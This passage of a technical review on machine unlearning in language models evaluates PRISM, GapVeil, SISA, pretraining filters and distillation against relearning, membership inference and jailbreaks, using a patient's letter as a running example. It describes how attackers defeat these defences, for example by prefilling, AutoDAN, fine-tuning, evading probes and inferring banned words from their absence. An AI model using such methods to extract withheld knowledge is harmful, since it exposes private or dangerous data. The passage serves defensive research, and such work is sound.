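The model with LAT was more useful, but it recovered almost all the original wording within 50 steps of fine-tuning on a quarter of the texts. That fine-tuning can hardly have taught it the rest word for word, especially since the NPO model recovered almost nothing from the same process. Familiarity with the forgotten texts was also nearly as high in the model with LAT as in the original. Yan and colleagues perturbed only one layer, while Sheshadri and colleagues recommend perturbing four spread throughout the network, so LAT might do better when applied that way.

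A good membership score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten a text. The plain RMU model's PrivLeak of −2.9 falls within the range from −5 to 5 that Yan and colleagues treat as ideal, yet the text was still in its weights. The model had also lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep, which can make a model look private.

### Calibrating one record at a time

To resist membership inference, a developer has to give each forgotten record the loss it would have had if the model had never seen it. One way is to stop unlearning each record when it reaches that loss, but when Hayes and colleagues tried this, the probability the model assigned to many records kept falling afterwards.

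Calibration could correct this overshoot. The developer sets a target $t_x$ for each record $x$ and replaces the usual forget loss with

$$\sum_{x\in D_f}\big(L(x;\theta)-t_x\big)^2$$

If the target loss for Vogt's letter is 3.2, training raises the loss from 3.0 towards the target and lowers it again if it overshoots to 3.6. The target has to come from models trained without the letter, or from letters similar enough to stand in for it. Training those models takes a lot of computation, and similar letters may give the wrong target if Vogt's is unusual.

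Calibrating the loss to exactly the average would give attackers a new clue. Suppose losses on Vogt's letter average 3.2 both in models that never saw it and in calibrated models, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first group and only 0.01 in the second. A loss of 3.20 is then ten times more likely in a calibrated model than in one that never saw the letter. An attacker who knows the method and guesses "forgotten" whenever the loss is within about 0.02 of the average would be right 90% of the time. The developer should therefore draw each target at random from the range of losses in models that never saw the record, for example 3.11 for one letter and 3.27 for another.

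Even perfect calibration covers only the text the developer measured the loss on. A translation of Vogt's letter, or a question about it, might still have a lower loss than it would in a retrained model, and a jailbreak could exploit that. Calibration also doesn't constrain the weights, so fine-tuning might still bring back the date of her treatment.

### How PRISM combines its defences

PRISM has three parts. The first is a probe that reads the average hidden state at one layer and learns to tell forget-set texts from retained ones. Yan and colleagues train it on ordinary hidden states $z$ and on slightly altered versions,

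$$z_{adv}=z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L)$$

where $L$ is the probe's own loss. The formula shifts every number in the hidden state by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the probe's error larger, so the probe learns to give the same verdict despite small changes. Yan and colleagues then freeze the probe and train the language model until the probe classifies the hidden states of forget-set texts as harmless. This is meant to defend against jailbreaks.

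The second part applies SAM to the sum of the NPO loss and the probe loss, as a defence against relearning. The third part keeps forgetting from damaging retained knowledge. If $g_f$ is the gradient for forgetting and $g_r$ the gradient for the retained data, PRISM replaces $g_f$ with

$$g_f^\perp=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose $g_f=(-3,4)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$. A small step against $g_f$ would raise the retain loss because it increases the first weight. The formula gives $(0,4)$ instead, and a small step against that leaves both the first weight and the retain loss unchanged.

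Yan and colleagues' explanation of why the probe should stop jailbreaks is not entirely convincing. They start from earlier evidence that successful jailbreaks make a harmful prompt look harmless inside the model. PRISM then trains the model so that forgotten texts look harmless too, which seems to be the same change a jailbreak makes. The training may still help for a different reason, if "harmless" here means that the hidden state no longer contains the forgotten content.

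As evidence, Yan and colleagues measured how far the forgotten texts lie from the probe's decision boundary. The median distance rose from 0.68 in the original model to 0.85 after PRISM. An increase was to be expected, because PRISM had trained the model to satisfy this same probe. For the texts closest to the boundary, SAM without any probe produced most of the improvement.

### How PRISM holds up against relearning

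The next table shows the results of the main relearning test on the Harry Potter books. Each entry gives the score after unlearning, then the score after 100 steps of fine-tuning on texts from the forget set.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten texts | Knowledge of retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 20.6 | 0.0 → 34.1 | 31.3 → 61.3 |
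| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 15.6 | 0.0 → 35.4 | 32.8 → 60.7 |
| PRISM | 0.0 → 6.8 | 0.0 → 33.0 | 49.6 → 63.2 |

PRISM did best at keeping the original wording from returning, and during unlearning it preserved much more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. But after an attacker's fine-tuning, the model regained 72% of its original score on questions about the forgotten books, about the same as with plain NPO. PRISM is therefore an improvement for a copyright holder who objects to verbatim copying, but after this much fine-tuning it offers almost no extra protection to someone like Vogt, whose treatment date the model could state in any words.

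PRISM's advantage was smaller when the attacker had only 100 texts. After 100 steps, its verbatim recall was 13.3, compared with 17.4 for SAM. Its knowledge score was 37.5, slightly worse than SAM's 33.6. With 200 texts, PRISM's knowledge score was only 24.4. It is hard to see why more of the forgotten text should restore less knowledge, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

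On the news articles, PRISM's protection against this attack nearly vanished. After 100 steps, verbatim recall was 56.0, compared with 58.3 in the original model. Knowledge of the forgotten articles was 52.9, compared with 63.9. Some of this may be new memorisation, because the fine-tuning texts came from the forget set. Yan and colleagues did not test for this by fine-tuning a retrained model for comparison.

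Yan and colleagues also removed the parts of PRISM one at a time and repeated the relearning test on the books. Without SAM, verbatim recall after 100 steps rose from 6.8 to 16.7. Without the probe, it rose to 11.1, and the knowledge score rose from 33.0 to 41.0. The probe therefore seems to help against relearning, although it was meant to stop jailbreaks. Without the gradient correction, the model's retained knowledge fell to 1.3 after 50 steps, compared with 46.6 for the full method.

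A low score early in an attack can also come from damage to the model as a whole. With SAM, the score for retained knowledge fell from 32.8 to 8.7 in the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, then rose to 60.7 by step 100. At step 50 the model showed no knowledge of the forgotten books, but it had also lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep. An auditor who stopped at that point would have mistaken temporary damage for resistance to the attack.

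### How PRISM holds up against jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, Yan and colleagues trained different models to forget dangerous biology and other harmful requests. The table shows success rates for a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights. Multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over a conversation, and AutoDAN automatically searches for a prompt that works. XSTest is a set of questions for detecting models that refuse too much.

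| Method | Prefilling | Multi-turn | AutoDAN | Refusals on XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2% | 24.2% | 17.8% | 87.8% | 41.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 30.0% | 20.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 23.2% |
| NPO with retain training | 40.0% | 32.6% | 10.2% | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| NPO with SAM | 32.5% | 24.1% | 0.6% | 100% | 27.9% |
| PRISM | 29.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 26.2% |

PRISM stopped AutoDAN completely, but prefilling still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The MMLU scores suggest that much of the improvement came from the model losing most of its knowledge, which left it little to reveal. PRISM's score is barely above the 25% that guessing gives, and gradient ascent, which also reduced the model to guessing, resisted the attacks almost as well. Yan and colleagues did not repeat the jailbreaks with parts of PRISM removed, so the results don't show how much the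 probe contributed.

DOOR, which combines refusal training with a form of NPO, did better than PRISM against multi-turn attacks, holding their success rate to 18.8%, although the paper says PRISM had the lowest rate against every attack. The results were more encouraging for Ministral, a model with 8 billion weights. PRISM lowered the success rate of prefilling from 28.6% to 17.5% and of multi-turn attacks from 17.9% to 7.8%. Ministral also lost a great deal of knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 64.0% to 38.5%, but it still scored well above guessing.

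The refusal figures are harder to interpret because they may measure something other than unnecessary refusals. A rate of 100% would be a serious fault if the questions were all harmless, but the original Ministral model already had a rate of 99.5%, which would make it useless for ordinary conversation. Yan and colleagues do acknowledge that PRISM sometimes refuses too much.

These attacks also test safety more than forgetting. A language model judged whether each response broke a broad policy covering hate speech and harassment as well as biological weapons. The prefilling text was 15 or 20 tokens from a correct answer, so the attacker supplied part of the content. A model retrained without the forget set might sometimes continue such an answer too, but Yan and colleagues did not test one.

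### How PRISM holds up against membership inference

PRISM's paper combines forgetting, utility and privacy into one score. On the news articles, this score is 0.522 for PRISM and 0.000 for NPO with SAM, but the two methods are much closer on the underlying measures of knowledge. PRISM scored 45.5 on knowledge of the forgotten articles and 43.6 on knowledge of the retained ones, while NPO with SAM scored 46.9 and 41.6.

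The gap comes from how Yan and colleagues calculate the overall score. They rescale each method's PrivLeak relative to the other methods in the comparison, so the worst method gets a privacy score of zero. They then take the cube root of the product of the privacy score and the other two scores, so a zero in any one makes the overall score zero. SAM had the worst PrivLeak by a tiny margin, so its overall score was zero despite its good results on the other measures.

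The paper's appendix gives PRISM a raw PrivLeak of −28.4 on the books, almost the same as SAM's −28.5. After unlearning with either method, the forgotten text still looked too much like training data. PRISM's rescaled privacy score was still 0.89 out of 1, because even the best method in the comparison had a PrivLeak of −24.9.

On the news articles, PRISM's PrivLeak was 82.6, which is better than SAM's 109.6 but still indicates extreme over-unlearning. If the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, as in Lee and colleagues' test, the membership inference attack on the PRISM model rated a forgotten article as less likely to be training data than an unseen one in about 86% of pairs. Yan and colleagues tried seven weights for the probe loss, and PrivLeak ranged from 82.6 to 102.5 without any clear pattern. They used the weight that gave the lowest PrivLeak, so some of PRISM's advantage over SAM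 may come from that choice.

Relearning then reversed the leak. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on news articles, PrivLeak went from 82.6 to −99.9, close to the original model's −99.1. On the books, it went from −28.4 to −5.1 after 50 steps, which would count as almost perfect privacy, but reached −63.7 after 100. Here too, part of the final leak may come from new memorisation.

Yan and colleagues didn't test any single PRISM model against all three attacks. They ran the jailbreaks on models that had unlearned dangerous biology, and the relearning and membership inference tests on models that had unlearned books or news. The two groups of models had different starting weights and forget sets, and the probe read a different layer in each. The results therefore can't show that one model would withstand both a jailbreak and either of the other attacks. Yan and colleagues also note that they have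 no formal guarantee that the defences strengthen each other.

### Other methods with several goals

*Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* uses one mathematical framework for both unlearning and jailbreak defence, looking for the smallest change to the weights that meets a given condition. For unlearning, the model must no longer be able to produce certain words, and for jailbreak defence it must withstand particular attacks. The simplest version, which imposes the condition at individual points, worked better and needed less computation than one that guards against a worst case.

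A very small change should preserve utility, but weight-distance methods are designed to do the opposite, and fine-tuning or quantization could easily undo it. Blocking words is also a narrow kind of forgetting, because a model that can't write "hepatitis C" might still say that Vogt has a viral liver infection and name the drug she took. If the model never used the term for anyone, a user would also notice that something was missing.

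In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to make a model forget a subject, keep its knowledge of neighbouring subjects and resist prefilling. They argue that these goals interfere with each other partly because the training data come in different forms, such as book chapters for one goal and questions for another. When they rewrote all the data as questions and answers, the gradients for the three goals, which had been almost unrelated, pointed in similar directions.

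Their training uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher gets an instruction for each goal, for example to withhold information about Harry Potter, and the student has to behave the same way without seeing the instruction. If $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the teacher's and student's scores for token $i$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i\in T}d(s_i,t_i)+\alpha\sum_{j\in S}d(s_j,t_j)$$

where $T$ contains the teacher's highest-scoring tokens, $S$ the student's, and $d$ measures the difference between two scores. The first sum teaches the student what to say. The second lowers the score of any forgotten answer that the student still favours and the teacher doesn't.

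On Harry Potter, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 70.5% to 12.5%, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 16.0%. The model kept most of its other abilities, with its MMLU score falling only from 60.8% to 59.2%. PRISM's Llama-2 model struck a much worse balance, although the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and correct answers reduced prefilling success further, to 1.5%, but lowered MMLU to 50.2%.

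Zhong and colleagues trained and tested their method only against prefilling, so the result may not extend to other jailbreaks. They report no relearning or membership inference test. The missing relearning test is more worrying, because the teacher model still contains what it learned about Harry Potter and merely follows an instruction not to reveal it. Giving the base model the right instruction for each question, without any training, reduced prefilling success to 6.7%. A student model that copies this behaviour could easily learn to withhold the content without losing it. Zhong and colleagues also restrict their method to whole subjects, so it isn't meant for a request like Vogt's.

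### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that predate the defence, but a real attacker can read the paper and adapt an attack to the defence's weaknesses. Yan and colleagues say an adaptive attacker could easily get round earlier defences that use probes, yet their own tests are only partly adaptive. AutoDAN searched for new prompts against each unlearned model, but the multi-turn attack used the same conversations for every model, and neither attack targeted the probe. An attacker with the weights could train a similar probe and search for prompts that change the model's answer without changing the probe's output.

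Their relearning attack was also limited to 400 texts and 150 steps. The obvious way to attack SAM is to vary the learning rate and the length of training, as Deeb and Roger did to overcome RepNoise. Against a defence against LAT-style perturbations, an attacker could try changes larger than $\epsilon$, or changes at layers that the developer didn't perturb.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) shows that a standard attack can be misleading. In image classifiers that had unlearned a class, the usual fine-tuning attacks with a few forgotten images failed to restore accuracy on that class, but the model's internal features still grouped its images together. The paper's new attack averages the features of a few forgotten images into a prototype, then recognises other images of the class by their closeness to it. Running the same test on a model retrained without the class is essential, since good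 general features can group images of a class the model has never seen.

A developer can respond to a stronger attack by strengthening the defence, but this usually lowers accuracy. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a penalty on neurons that appear to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the unlearned model was highly vulnerable to both attacks in the test. A weight of 0.001 reduced this vulnerability, but at 0.01 the model began to lose accuracy on questions it should still have answered correctly, and at 1.0 it also did worse on the retained data it had trained on. Certified methods also lose accuracy, but their developers don't have to predict future attacks.

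## Output filters and models rebuilt without the data

Instead of changing a trained model's weights, developers can filter its answers before users see them or train a new model without the unwanted data. A filter needs little computation but offers no protection once an attacker has the weights. A rebuilt model can withstand much more fine-tuning, but the developer has to pay for the training and know in advance what to leave out.

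### Checking the answer before release

The simplest filter reads the user's prompt and blocks questions about the forgotten subject. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-Round Thinking* that such filters fail against very simple attacks. When they combined several questions in one prompt, accuracy on dangerous knowledge rose from 24.9% to as much as 67.0%. The original Zephyr-7B scores about 65% on WMDP's biology questions, so the filter gave almost no protection. Filtering in general has this weakness because the model behind the filter still has all its knowledge.

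Adding a simple prefix to a question increased leakage about fictional people by up to 1,150 times. This ratio alone doesn't show how high leakage rose. If leakage is a probability, it must have started below 0.1%, but it could have risen to 1% or to 90%.

Their own method, PoRT, checks the answer as well as the question. Suppose the insurer asks, "What are the clinic's opening hours, and when did Hanne Vogt begin treatment?" The language model first cleans the prompt and drafts an answer, guided by a few examples. A judge then examines both together. Even if it fails to flag the second question, it can still detect "March 2019" in the draft. When confidence in an answer is low, the model revises it, more than once if necessary.

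Chen, Cao and colleagues report that PoRT resists adversarial prompts better than earlier methods without making the model less useful. They tested only prompt-based attacks, so their results don't cover membership inference or relearning. Someone with the weights could run the model without the judge, so they wouldn't need a relearning attack.

Other filters act at different points. *DRAGON* (Wang et al., 2026) uses a separate reasoning model to steer the answer through the prompt. *STaR* (2026) covers both the final answer and the reasoning steps that some models write before it.

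Filters are better suited to blocking dangerous knowledge than to protecting personal data, because a filter that protects Vogt has to recognise questions about her. If it uses a list of names, anyone who steals the list learns which patients asked for erasure.

### Evidence of deletion

A filter also gives Vogt no evidence that the company did anything about her letter. Tiwary and colleagues want their comparison of the original and unlearned models to supply it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, their statistic is

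$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_0(y_t)-\log p_u(y_t)\big]$$

where $p_0$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token after the question and the earlier tokens. Retained answers should have a gap $G$ near zero, and forgotten ones a large gap. If an unlearning method doesn't produce this difference, a step called GapWiden trains the unlearned model further to minimise

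$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\max(0,\,6-G)\big]+\text{a penalty on gaps in retained answers}$$

A gap of 6 means that the unlearned model assigns each token of the answer a probability about 400 times lower, on average, than the original model did. After this step, the statistic perfectly separated forgotten from retained answers for an 8-billion-parameter model unlearned with gradient ascent. Before the step, its AUC was 0.62.

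GapWiden makes forgotten answers stand out to users too, so a second step, the sampler GapVeil, hides the unlearned model from them:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates the gap between the two models on this draft and releases the draft if the gap is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise it bans the content words in the draft and has the original model write another.
4. After three more drafts, it releases the one with the smallest gap, even if that gap is still above the threshold.

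The table shows averages over the eleven unlearning methods compared, before and after adding GapVeil (and GapWiden where needed). The TOFU and RWKU models had 8 billion weights, and the MUSE models had 7 billion. The last column counts any AUC below 0.5 as 0.5.

| Benchmark | Forgotten content left out | Retained content kept | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% of authors | 90.4% → 92.7% | 63.1% → 95.5% | 0.62 → 0.50 |
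| RWKU, 20 people | 85.0% → 81.2% | 60.1% → 68.6% | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| MUSE, news | 57.5% → 88.7% | 56.9% → 38.0% | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| MUSE, books | 76.0% → 91.7% | 42.0% → 40.0% | 0.58 → 0.55 |

The gain in retained content on TOFU is unsurprising because users now receive the original model's answers. On the news articles, the sampler rejected many harmless answers. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this to the forget and retain sets being the same size and sharing many names and phrases.

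GapVeil gives less protection against membership inference than its leakage scores suggest. For a 3-billion-weight model, those scores were almost perfect, but in a separate analysis every method's AUC was still 0.11 to 0.15 away from 0.5 after GapVeil. Both results could be true if most of the AUCs had fallen to between 0.35 and 0.39, in which case an attacker could reach 0.61 to 0.65 by reversing the predictions. GapVeil still helped against the worst leaks, but it did not improve gradient ascent, whose AUC had been only 0.10 away from 0.5 beforehand.

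### What GapVeil still gives away

Banning words doesn't always remove a fact. One TOFU question asks whether an author's books are used in teaching. The original model answered that several health science courses use them, and GapVeil's answer was that institutions around the world use them as textbooks. "Yes" is an easy guess, so this isn't strong evidence of a leak, but the forgetting score wouldn't detect a real leak of this kind because it is based on particular words.

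GapVeil can also give false answers. When asked about an author who teaches at the University of Karachi, it answered that she had no ties to any educational institution. This is harmless when the author is invented, but the same system might give an insurer the answer that Vogt had been treated for a disease she never had. A retrained model could make the same kind of mistake.

The insurer could also work out the treatment date by asking for it repeatedly. Suppose the original model's first draft is almost always "March 2019". The system rejects it and bans "March" and "2019" from the next draft. If the model then chooses evenly among the other months and years of the decade, 100 answers will contain each of the other nine years about 11 times and each of the other eleven months about 9 times. March and 2019 will almost never appear, so the insurer can infer the date from their absence.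 Tiwary and colleagues' attacker would miss this pattern because it scores each answer separately. It also doesn't measure response times, although questions about Vogt would usually take longer because they need extra drafts.

They tested GapVeil only against this text-based membership attack, not against jailbreaks or relearning. Every answer comes from the original model, so anyone who obtains that model has everything the company claims to have deleted. This also weakens the evidence offered to Vogt. A large gap shows that the company has a second model that assigns her letter a low probability, but the model that answers users still contains it.

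### Retraining only part of the model

A developer who wants the data out of the weights can reduce the amount of retraining by planning for deletions in advance. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each record belongs to one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model.

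Suppose the company divides 10,000 clinic letters into ten equal shards and trains one model on each, which takes 100 hours in total. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume, retraining the model that used Vogt's letter takes 10 hours.

Dividing each shard into slices can reduce the retraining time further. The company trains each model on the first fifth of its shard, saves a copy, continues on the first two fifths, saves another copy, and so on. If the total time is divided into 15 equal parts, the five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of them. If Vogt's letter is in the fourth slice, the company can go back to the copy saved after the third stage and repeat only the last two, which takes 9 of the 15 parts, or 6 hours. If her letter is in the first slice, the company has to repeat all five stages, so slicing saves no time.

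The advantage disappears when many people request deletion at once, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also notes. The next table assumes that requests fall on the ten shards at random and excludes the savings from slices.

| Deletion requests handled together | Shards affected, on average | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 hours |
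| 10 | 6.5 | 65 hours |
| 30 | 9.6 | 96 hours |

Removing a whole subject is just as difficult, because random sharding spreads its data across every model. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of SISA for removing entire classes from image networks.

Using more shards makes a single deletion faster but leaves each model with less data to learn from. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but needs help, such as transfer learning, on complex ones. For the clinic's letters, transfer learning could mean starting all ten models from the same public language model, which was not trained on the letters, and dividing only the fine-tuning data. Dividing the pretraining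 data would be much more damaging, since each model would learn from only a tenth of the text.

SISA's protection comes from how it trains models, so it doesn't depend on an attack failing. After retraining, no weight depends on Vogt's letter, so membership inference, jailbreaks and relearning can't find any trace of it in the new models. But an attacker who kept the old versions can still compare them with the new ones.

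### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to dangerous biology and some without it. Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two keywords, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strongest version removed them all. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

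O'Brien and colleagues also found a serious weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, without any knowledge of biology. When fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to the high forties, part of the gain may therefore come from regaining a test-taking habit. They used two stricter versions of the test. The first removes every question that three other models could all guess from the options alone, which leaves 868. In the second, the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

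The filtered models were also much harder to attack by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on dangerous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, whereas other researchers had undone most earlier defences within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' dangerous knowledge stayed lower than that of models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations for dangerous text to be at right angles to their original values. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

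O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers can use the filtered ones in place of the retrained model that most WMDP studies lack.

The resistance has limits, since the longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and a determined attacker could train for longer. Finding good data may be harder, because the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to create. The filter also had an advantage in this test because its keywords came from the same collection of papers used for the attack. A developer without such a collection might miss more.

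### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when a prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models with and without a paper abstract that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

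In other prompt attacks, filtering did better than circuit breaking against optimised prompts but worse against prompts containing 16 example questions and answers. The main experiments did not include membership inference.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the final phase of training. They expected this to make the models more resistant, but it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the false texts made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

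Filtering may work less well for behaviour than for facts. In separate 2025 papers, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the Maini study and found that filtering did not consistently help against fine-tuning either. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn scientific facts but can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness, from almost anything. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their models and training, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

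### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering the training data doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. If the teacher no longer shows an ability, a student that starts from random weights has little opportunity to learn it.

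Their first experiment shows why the student's starting point matters, and reproduces the problem from the three-weight example in a real network. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that had imitated the English model from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

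In practice, a developer has no retrained model to use as a teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues used unlearned models instead, and the students still relearned far more slowly than their teachers. The result depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. On an arithmetic task, a model unlearned with RMU was a relatively poor teacher because it had kept more of the unwanted ability and lost more of the wanted one than a model unlearned by maximising uncertainty.

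To reduce the computation, their method UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights:

$$\theta_{student}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give $0.4\times0.50+0.06\times0.20=0.212$. The developer then repairs the damage by distillation. A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection but requires a longer repair.

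At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee, Foote and colleagues consider this a major advantage because they regard filtering an entire training set as impractical. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered an entire training set for one subject using less than 1% of the training computation, which makes needing fewer labels less important. UNDO is more attractive to a developer who was already planning to distil the model into a smaller one.

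The evidence for larger models is weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, Lee, Foote and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. Shrinking alone erases nothing, since multiplying the weights by 4/3 would restore them, so the protection had to come from the distillation that followed. The distillation set was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining data. UNDO slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and computer security knowledge, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other defences achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general performance. More distillation might repair the damage, but it would take more compute.

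The relearning attacks on the small models lasted 500 steps, a twentieth of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. Lee, Foote and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or membership inference. A student copies the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher is unusually uncertain about Vogt's letter, the student may be too, and an attacker could use membership inference to recognise the deletion. The method aims to remove abilities, and its forget set need not match particular training records.

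### Weights that a developer can remove

A developer could also train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in weights that can later be deleted. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in 2024, masks parts of the gradient during training so that chosen texts update only chosen weights. A developer could send the updates from virology papers to one part of the network, keep that part in a version for approved laboratories, and delete it from the public version. By contrast, removing BLADE's adapters restores the knowledge they hide.

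The developer must label at least some of the texts before training. Training on an unlabelled paper that contains the same facts can update the rest of the network, and deleting the chosen weights won't remove what the model learned there. Knowledge shared with harmless subjects is also hard to confine. A model needs general biology to understand virology, so the developer has to decide whether general biology belongs in the weights to be deleted. A relearning test on the reduced model would show whether the targeted knowledge was confined to those weights, especially if the developer compared the model with one trained on filtered data.

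### A later request about one person

Filtering before pretraining can't fulfill Hanne Vogt's request, because the company has already trained on her letter by the time she asks. The company can leave the letter out of its next model, but it can't start a new pretraining run every time someone requests deletion. A filter that catches most documents about biology may also be too crude to find every document about one person. It would find letters that contain Vogt's name but could miss one that refers only to "the patient we saw in March".

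SISA suits her request better if the company split its fine-tuning data before training and receives only a few requests at a time. An output filter could make the date harder to obtain while the company retrains, but it wouldn't remove the letter from the weights.

The company could also keep patients' letters out of training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. The company could store the clinic's letters the same way and limit access to the clinic's doctors. If Vogt then asked for erasure, the company could delete her letter from the database in a minute, and it wouldn't need to make the model unlearn the letter because the model was never trained on it.
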